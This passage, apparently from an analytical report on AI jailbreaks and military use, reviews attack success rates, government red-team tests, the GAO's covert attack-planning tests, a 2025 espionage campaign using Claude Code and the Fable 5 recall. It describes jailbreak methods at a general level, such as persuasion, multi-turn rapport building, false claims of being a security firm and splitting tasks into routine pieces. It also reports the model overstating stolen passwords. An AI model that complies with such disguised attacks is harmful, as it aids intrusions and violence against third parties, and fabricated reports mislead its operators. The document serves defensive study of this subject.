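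This last argument is doubtful. An attacker that writes better might well improve one-shot persuasion the most, because that method depends entirely on the quality of a single message, while tree search can make up for weak writing by trying more versions. Still, it would be surprising if a new attacker of about the same size explained the entire eighteenfold rise. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

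Persuasion matters for military systems because it needs no feedback, and an outsider who plants text in a file usually gets none. If a single well-written message works almost as often as a full search, not seeing the model's responses hurts that attacker much less. The study doesn't test this directly, because all its persuasive messages were sent as user requests rather than hidden in documents.

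### What repeated attempts add

The earlier calculation for repeated attempts works for any success rate. If n independent tries each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The 5.02% rate for tree search on Fable 5 does not show that an attacker who runs 20 searches will probably get any answer they want, because the searches may not be independent or have the same chance of success for every question.

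However, 5.02% is an average over thousands of different requests. Imagine that the library's chatbot is meant to keep the endings of 100 novels secret, but gives away five of them to anyone who asks persuasively and never gives away the other 95. One try at each novel yields five endings, a success rate of 5%, and 20 tries at each yield the same five. If the chatbot instead had a 5% chance of giving away the ending on every try, one try at each novel would also yield about five endings, but 20 tries at each would yield about 64. A single round of testing therefore can't distinguish these two chatbots.

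Real models are probably somewhere in between. If half the novels had a 10% chance per try and half had none, the average would still be 5%, but 20 tries at each would yield about 44 endings. As long as tries at the same request are independent, unequal chances always make the true figure lower than the formula's. This is because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ flattens as p rises, so above-average chances add less to the total than below-average chances take away.

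Franco's results show this pattern. About half of the successful tree searches ended at the first of the three levels (247 of 477 for Fable 5 and 364 of 670 for Fable 5.1). These shares are approximate because the totals differ from the numbers of confirmed jailbreaks. The first level has at most three of the 24 possible prompts, so it would produce only about an eighth of the successes if every prompt had the same chance. The most likely explanation is that the attack succeeded almost immediately on the easy requests, leaving the hard ones for later levels. Refinement against Opus 4.8 also had most of its successes in the first two rounds.

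Repetition can help, though. Xu and colleagues made ten tries at each of 12 harmful questions with various attacks on older models. All ten tries had the same result on six of the questions with one-shot persuasion, but on only three with iterative refinement. Results varied on the other questions, so an attacker who failed once could succeed by trying again.

The formula works much better for an attacker who will accept any forbidden answer, like someone who wants to embarrass the library, than for one who needs a particular piece of information, such as a missing step in making a nerve agent. Someone who asks for the endings of 20 novels picked at random from a large collection has about a 64% chance of getting at least one, even if the chatbot guards most of them perfectly.

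Franco also warns that, at rates like these, millions of interactions a day would produce a steady stream of harmful output. But the rates apply only to deliberate attacks, presumably a small share of those interactions, so the amount of harmful output depends more on the number of attackers than on total traffic.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) reported a far higher success rate, 97.14%, in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in Nature Communications. They used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to attack nine target models. Each attacker received one of 70 harmful goals and some advice on persuasion, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without further help.

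In this method the target receives the whole conversation, whereas in the usual form of iterative refinement it receives only the latest version of the prompt. The attacker can therefore start with harmless small talk and gradually become more demanding. The attackers flattered the target or tried to build rapport in about 85% of their messages, and presented the request as education or research in about 69%.

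The 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals led to at least one reply with the top harm score across all conversations between the attackers and targets. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, each goal had 360 chances. The results for individual targets are much more informative. DeepSeek-V3 gave a reply with the top score for 90% of the goals, and GPT-4o for 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 2.86%, or two of the 70 goals, even with all four attackers counted together.

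The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the goals against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that the attack requires reasoning, because a non-reasoning model in the attacker's place produced only four top-scoring replies out of 900. They tested only one such model, though, and Qwen3's low success rate shows that reasoning isn't sufficient.

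The researchers call the trend "alignment regression", meaning that more capable models can undermine the safeguards of earlier ones. Their results support the more limited claim that an off-the-shelf model can now do what used to require a skilled attacker. The attacks also depended on advice the researchers wrote. When the researchers told the attacking models only to jailbreak the target, the models did not appear to succeed.

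The researchers also found a simple defence for operators. They added a fixed instruction to every incoming message, telling the target model to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had sought harmful content. In a test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 prompts then led to a top-scoring reply. The researchers did not measure how many legitimate requests the instruction would block, which would matter a good deal to an analyst who routinely works on weapons.

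### Why published rates cannot be ranked

Claude Sonnet 4 looks very safe in this experiment, at 2.86%, but very unsafe in the test by Hong and colleagues, where the encoding attack worked on 68% of requests. Both results can be correct because the attacks, the requests and the standard of success were different. Hagendorff and colleagues reserved their top score for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, and declined to compare their rate with anyone else's.

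Hong and colleagues, who reviewed 272 papers on the subject, argue that a success rate describes a combination of five things: the target model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. Two rates are directly comparable only if every relevant setting matches except the one under study. Their experiments show that even a seemingly minor setting, such as which helper model writes part of the prompt, can matter a lot. Against the same small target, one attack succeeded on 27% of requests with one helper and 61% with another. Four helpers together would have succeeded on 88%, because each succeeded on some requests where the others failed.

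How replies are judged can matter even more. Hong and colleagues had the same judge assess saved replies from that experiment twice, once alongside the original harmful request and once alongside the attacker's disguised prompt. For replies obtained with one of the helpers, the success rate was 6.2% with the original request and 92.8% with the disguised prompt. Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with people and found that a single model asked for a yes-or-no verdict misjudged the overall success rate by 11.66 percentage points. A group of models that assessed different aspects of the reply was off by only 0.34 points, but cost much more.

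A low success rate can also mean that the target model could not carry out the disguised request. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests. Under attack the average fell to 24.8%, at least partly because the model could not decode some of the disguised prompts. The lower rate therefore does not show that the model is robust, and a more capable successor might both understand the prompts and comply.

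Older figures for the same kinds of attack are therefore hard to compare with these. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a success rate of up to 94% for tree search on GPT-4o, with about 30 queries. The rate on Fable 5.1 was 8.75%. Some of the difference is probably real progress, but nobody can tell how much without running both models through the same test.

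Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable. When Xu and colleagues ran iterative refinement against ten models under the same conditions, it succeeded on 80% of requests to Qwen3-235B and 14% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted this attack better. But another attack in the same study worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79.5% of the time, so the model isn't safe in general. Xu and colleagues also examined 28 earlier evaluations and surveys, 20 of which measured attacks only by success rate and didn't consider, for example, whether an attack works consistently or carries over to other models.

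Franco recommends that organisations deploying a model test every version for every category of harm, because an update can make a model safer in one area and less safe in another. Such tests are expensive, and Franco abandoned iterative refinement against Fable 5.1 after the project ran out of credits to pay for the model. An attacker may spend less because they can stop at the first success.

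## Government tests of deployed models and a real espionage campaign

Franco's success rates measure how often an attack works on a model without its usual filters, not how long a skilled person needs to break a finished product. The best public evidence on the time needed comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, often with the developers' help.

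### How long an expert needs

The institute's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies explains that such a jailbreak must consistently produce accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a harmful project would require.

The AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

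Jailbreaking now takes longer, at least for some models. The institute tested two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

The comparison covers only two models, which the institute does not name, and the two experts had different tasks. The first only had to find and apply a public jailbreak, while the second had to invent one. If someone posted the seven-hour jailbreak online, the next attacker might need only minutes to use it, unless the developer had already fixed it. The gain therefore depends on how quickly developers find and fix jailbreaks, which the institute lists among the reasons for it. Seven hours is also not much time for a foreign intelligence service,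 though the institute expects a novice would take far longer.

Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack. CyberScoop reported that when the institute tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI gave it access to prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with no guardrails, and internal monitoring models. An outside expert without this help would probably need longer to find a jailbreak.

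In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government says that developers are making "huge strides", which is fair for biology on the best-defended models. On other subjects, the testers often found jailbreaks much more easily, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find online worked on some recent systems.

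The AI Security Institute gives two reasons why safeguards work better on some subjects than others. Developers build some classifiers to detect only one kind of misuse, and subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a chatbot how to make a virus more dangerous, but programmers routinely ask about security flaws. Much of what a military planner needs to ask also has common innocent uses.

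More capable models were not reliably safer. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Developers' effort on defences seemed to matter much more. This fits Wei and colleagues' prediction that larger models alone would not solve the problem.

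The institute's researchers have since automated some of the search. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searches for jailbreaks using only whether the classifier blocked each attempt. It found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, which had survived thousands of hours of attacks by people. However, the classifiers flag many of the program's attempts, so a developer who monitors accounts over time has a good chance of catching the attacker.

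All this testing depends on the developers' consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. The institute has since tested a pre-release Claude model, so it did not lose access altogether.

Governments also keep some results secret. According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the US National Security Agency reviewed several language models in November 2024. People familiar with the classified review said it found security concerns with Grok that it did not find in other models, including Claude, and that the findings made some parts of the Pentagon wary of Grok. Grok is now on GenAI.mil. The public can't tell whether xAI fixed the problems or the Pentagon decided to accept them.

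### Models that anyone can download

The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a team of government scientists. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered unreleased models for CAISI's tests when the government extended the programme to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

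CAISI has also tested open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), it used a common jailbreaking technique to send openly malicious requests to DeepSeek and American models. R1-0528, the most resistant DeepSeek model, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could hijack agents built on these models.

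CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to sell abroad, so it had some interest in this result. But the gap is too large for that interest to explain, and DeepSeek also did badly in the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues. The 8% is only partly reassuring because it measures resistance to one common technique, whereas the British testers could use any technique and jailbroke every system.

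A developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Suppose the library's chatbot runs on the developer's own servers and a jailbreak for novel endings appears online. The developer can change the model or its filters that evening, and the jailbreak stops working for every reader at once. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), a reader who downloaded them can keep using the old version even after the developer releases a corrected one.

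She can also leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, as Qi and colleagues did. A model is often called "abliterated" when someone has switched off its refusal mechanism. US officials showed such models to members of Congress at a briefing, according to an account posted by the House Homeland Security Committee. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that models without safeguards had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb. This shows that the models no longer refused, but it doesn't show that their answers were correct.

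An army that runs an open-weight model on its own network can put its own filters around the model and install a corrected version when one appears. But an enemy can download the same model and practise jailbreaking it for months, with no developer watching the traffic.

Developers may be able to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain material from its training data. The AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can work without much damage to harmless abilities, but it is unclear how precise the method can be. It would also help little with knowledge that has many legitimate uses, such as how to find flaws in software.

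The quality of open-weight models limits what safeguards on closed ones can achieve. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Strong safeguards on a closed model can therefore keep a new hacking ability from most attackers for about half a year, which gives defenders some time to fix the flaws it would expose.

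### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested the four chatbots that Americans used most: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The companies didn't know about the tests at the time. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report for Senator Maggie Hassan.

GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Within 12 hours, each had produced information that could help someone plan and carry out the attack, including a method and specific targets. The prompts triggered safeguards in all four chatbots, but the investigators bypassed them with what GAO calls common techniques. GAO does not publish the prompts or say which chatbot produced which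 plan.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, describes the method in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with little knowledge of AI. They began with ready-made prompts from academic studies, MITRE and the US standards agency, but these failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, basing each new message on the previous reply, as in an adaptive attack. They had planned to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours but never needed half that time.

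The ready-made prompts failed, which supports Franco's finding that fixed disguises rarely work on leading models any more. But improvised prompts still worked, which suggests that resisting fixed disguises is a modest achievement. The attack may have been harder than the personas make it sound, because the testers posing as beginners had studied the research on jailbreaks. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

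GAO then checked the plans by visiting suggested locations and consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander. Its investigators did not build a device or verify every step. Brinsa explains that GAO calls a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out, which does not guarantee that the attack would succeed.

Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the plans contained mistakes. One put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. Such errors offer little protection against a careful attacker, who would notice them when visiting the site. The errors matter more to someone who relies on a model's description of a place they can't visit, as a targeting officer often must.

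On its summary page, GAO says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. This is the report's most important claim and its least well supported. GAO tested four chatbots but had no comparison team planning the same attacks with a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate. The chatbots probably did save a good deal of time, since people use them to save time on research.

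According to Mascaro, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said that it could not verify GAO's findings. Google said that the tests had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it works to improve safety with each release. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO has not published a second round of tests that would show whether the changes worked.

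Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO still came away with a viable plan. This is possible because an attack plan includes a great deal of harmless information about dates, roads and shops, and the attacker may need only a few forbidden details to complete it.

The success rate per response can therefore be very low even when the attacker gets everything they wanted. Anyone who tests a model for military use should count completed tasks as well as individual replies. GAO tested each chatbot only once, so its results can't be used to calculate a success rate by either measure. They also can't be used to rank the chatbots, because the scenarios differed and the results are anonymous.

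It is unclear whether developers could block plans like these without also blocking many ordinary requests. The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) describes a test of a jailbreak strategy on three popular platforms in late 2025. Its analysts concluded, with moderate confidence, that developers were unlikely to make models much safer while keeping them fully useful. The British results on biology show that this conclusion is too pessimistic for some subjects. It is more convincing for GAO's scenarios, because a request for the dates of large public events looks the same whether it comes from a terrorist or a food vendor.

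### The espionage campaign of 2025

Spies had already used the same weakness. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

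The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and carry out long tasks, and connected it to ordinary hacking tools. Claude should have refused to break into other people's networks, but the attackers told it that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and were testing a client's defences. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked routine, without showing Claude the overall purpose.

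This lie was particularly hard for a model to detect because real security firms break into their clients' networks with permission and ask for help with the same tasks. A request to check a server for weaknesses contains nothing that shows whether the server's owner has agreed. A model can't refuse all such requests without becoming useless to the people who defend networks, but if it accepts whatever users say, it will help anyone who lies.

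After a person chose a target, Claude did most of the remaining work. It mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It also documented its work so that the operators could continue later. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, such as approving the move from exploring a network to attacking it and deciding which data to take.

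The model's 80% to 90% share of the work is consistent with people having controlled everything important. A model can scan a thousand computers while a person makes one decision about which company to attack, and that decision may matter more than all the scans. But the model's share does mean that a small team could attack many more organisations at once than it could have by hand.

Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as secret discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, so Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An intelligence analyst who uses a model for legitimate work also has to check its results, but has less reason to suspect errors if its reports are usually right.

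Anthropic's refusal training failed in this case, and its monitoring worked, but late. The company noticed the activity, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. By then the attackers had got into some of the networks. On a classified military network, the operator would probably have to do this monitoring itself.

Several outside experts doubted parts of the account. Goodin collected some of their objections for Ars Technica in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold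 claims without evidence others could verify.

Zugec's objection is the most serious. Anthropic's report included no technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. Security companies usually publish these when they report an attack, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement. It first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

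Anthropic had a motive to publicize a story that made its model look powerful and the company look vigilant, but few companies would invent a story in which their product helped foreign spies steal from organizations like their customers. Attackers probably did lie to Claude about their purpose and use it in real break-ins, and critics mostly did not dispute this. The link to China and the 80% to 90% figure rest on Anthropic's word.

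GAO's tests also weaken Tentler's doubt. Investigators with no unusual access got all four chatbots past their refusals within a day, and in its reply to GAO, Anthropic named misrepresenting the purpose of a request, the method that had worked on Claude the year before. A developer can't solve this by studying the prompt more carefully, because the attacker writes the prompt, so it needs some other source of information about who is asking. A military system has an advantage because its users log in under their own names, but a login doesn't show what they intend to do with the answer.

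### Jailbreaks in ordinary use

Spies and auditors are unusual users, and the best-known study of what ordinary people do is *"Do Anything Now"* by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), named after an early type of prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character without any rules. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them (about 9%) as jailbreaks.

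The 9% figure applies to the prompts the researchers collected, not to all chatbot prompts, because they searched places where people show off unusual prompts and most users never post theirs. The study is more useful for showing how jailbreaks developed. It found 28 accounts that kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts had a success rate of 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

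Franco's results and GAO's early attempts suggest that prompts that old would now fail on most leading models, but new ones still appear quickly. In an earlier overview of malicious uses of AI, GAO mentions researchers who said they bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon.

ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI chatbots to plan mass shootings. It also cites Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases are weak evidence of how often jailbreaks occur, because some of the questions may have been ones a chatbot would answer without a jailbreak, such as a question about a building's opening hours.

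Working out how common jailbreaks are would require at least two figures, the number of conversations and the number in which a user got something the safeguards should have blocked. Developers release rough figures for total use, but none of the large ones appears to publish the second figure regularly. They also don't routinely publish how many people try, how many succeed after being refused, how long a new jailbreak works before they fix it, or how many legitimate requests the fix blocks. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, but it bans accounts for many reasons, including spam and fraud.

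Part of the reason is that developers don't know the answer themselves. Suppose the library's chatbot has a million conversations a month, and readers trick it into revealing an ending in 100 of them. Its monitoring flags 90% of those conversations and, by mistake, one in every thousand harmless ones. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged conversations are real cases, so more than nine in ten are false alarms. Staff could find the 90 by reading every flagged conversation. To estimate how many the monitoring missed, they would have to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, but with only ten missed cases in almost a million, even a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none.

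A developer could still publish the jailbreaks it finds and how it searched for them. If the method stayed the same, this would show whether jailbreaks were becoming more common, even if the total remained uncertain. The Pentagon could do the same for GenAI.mil. It has announced usage figures for the site, but not how often the models refuse requests or how often users get around those refusals.

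## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched the model off for every user for almost three weeks, so people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak also lost access.

### Release and recall

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its best hacking models to find flaws in their own systems. The programme had begun in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. Safeguards were therefore the main difference between Fable 5 and a model that Anthropic considered dangerous.

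Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Testers, including the US government and the AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that none found a universal jailbreak. This result was unusual because the institute had found one in every system it tested up to December 2025.

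Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software security flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its problems.

The government found out about the report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

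The government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explained that the Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so other developers could not tell what would get their own models withdrawn.

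### The dispute over the Amazon report

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic for not taking requests to fix the problem seriously enough. It also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

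A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Most of the sources on both sides are anonymous, and their accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a company may consider it cooperative to respond to such a demand by asking for evidence, even if officials see the request as stalling.

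On the technical question, the evidence favours Anthropic. When the company gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all three found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but two outside experts who read the research agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, wrote that the work was "not a jailbreak" but a way of prompting for "capabilities defenders need" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, posted that the findings were valid but revealed no unique capabilities that could justify such a response (quoted in TechSpot). A group of cybersecurity experts also asked the government in an open letter to lift the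 restrictions (PYMNTS, *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*).

Moussouris seems right about the danger but wrong to say this was not a jailbreak, though it was apparently a minor one. Anthropic meant Fable 5's safeguards to stop it from writing exploits automatically, and Amazon's researchers got it to write one. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws. The company acknowledged the exploit code on 30 June.

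"Apparently" is necessary because the comparison with weaker models shows that the output in Amazon's report was not dangerous but can't show what the same technique would have produced if the researchers had asked for something worse. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and no public evidence contradicts this, but the claim in the Fox Business article would be much more serious if it were true.

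The government also had a better reason to act quickly than its critics acknowledged. Anthropic had warned that models of this kind were dangerous without safeguards, and a partner trusted by both sides had found a weakness in them. Officials could not know in an afternoon how serious it was. That would justify a short pause for Fable 5, but it doesn't explain the ban on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to chosen organisations. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) gives a different reason for the order, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If that is true, the ban on Mythos 5 makes more sense, but the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the order.

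Anthropic's strongest objection was that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything new. The British tests support this, because withdrawing every model with a known jailbreak would have meant withdrawing every model the institute had tested.

### Government and defence users who lost access

After the June order, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Mythos 5, according to two people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is part of the Department of Defense. The department had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over contract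 terms, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview anyway.

The NSA's red teams, who attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, were among those affected. Senator Mark Warner had said on 11 June that the NSA's director told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that this was an authorised exercise, though many people online took it to be a real attack. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood the director. The official also said the red teams could no longer use Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing. If the exercise went even half as well as Warner suggested, the government had responded to a report about finding software vulnerabilities by removing one of its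 own best tools for finding weaknesses in classified networks.

There is no sign that the order disrupted targeting or office work. GenAI.mil did not offer Claude, and the order did not affect Anthropic's older models, so Maven could have kept running any it was still using.

America's closest intelligence partners fared worse because the order applied to foreigners. It covered Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and stopped the AI Security Institute from using models it was evaluating, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. A similar order against a model inside Maven could cut off NATO allies' officers during a joint operation. Military networks usually identify their users, so the military, unlike Anthropic, could at least keep the model running for Americans.

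The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, but his letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. More than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, were due to regain access to Mythos 5. It is unclear whether the NSA's red teams were among them. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

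Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for about 19 days. A service that lost 19 days and had no other failures that year would be available 94.8% of the time. Commercial cloud services often promise 99.9%, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the technology and security industries, although the model had been released only three days before it was suspended. The suspension would have disrupted customers far more if they had spent a year building their work around the model.

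The law firm Steptoe sensibly advised its readers not to let anything critical depend on a single model, but a second supplier helps only if the same event doesn't affect both. While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI complied with the administration's request to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, though its existing models kept working. For real protection, an army would have to keep a replacement installed, approved and tested on its own network, and have its staff practise using it.

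### How the safety margin works

For the repair, Anthropic adjusted the safety classifiers around Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request, the software passes the request to the older Opus 4.8.

In a post from early July, Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all requests in the two most dangerous categories. "Prohibited use" covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. "High-risk dual use" covers work that criminals do but that professional testers also do with permission, such as breaking into a network or writing an exploit. It also includes finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. The classifiers block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. They are meant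 to allow "benign use", such as debugging and installing security updates, but they block some of it by mistake.

The safety margin consists of the blocked requests that are probably harmless. Suppose the library's chatbot has a classifier that scores each question from 0 to 100 by how likely it is to be a request for an ending. In one month, readers ask for endings 100 times and ask 10,000 harmless questions. If the library blocks everything that scores above 80, it might stop 90 requests for endings and 20 harmless questions. If it lowers the limit to 40, it might stop 99 requests for endings and 500 harmless questions. The wider margin would then block nine more requests for endings, along with 480 more harmless questions.

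The margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. A disguise that takes 30 points off any question's score would lower a blunt request for the murderer's name from 95 to 65, which would get it past a limit of 80 but not a limit of 40. With the lower limit, the disguise works only on milder questions, such as whether the butler appears in the last chapter, which might fall from 60 to 30. The reader would then get past the classifier without learning who did it. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and puts Amazon's technique in the same group. A disguise that took off 60 points would defeat the lower limit as well, so the margin makes a serious jailbreak harder but doesn't rule one out.

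Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. Its biology safeguards were also strict, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives the question "What is protein?" as an example. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, ranking second. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The safeguards must have stopped it on roughly two in five of these exam questions, none of which were requests for weapons.

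The margin's position also depends on what other companies release. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, and to let it find the rest. As competitors improve, more requests become acceptable, even if Fable 5 stays the same. That is reasonable for a consumer product, but military users can't assume that a model will refuse the same requests in December that it refused in June.

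### What the repair bought and cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The figure does not cover other jailbreaks. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

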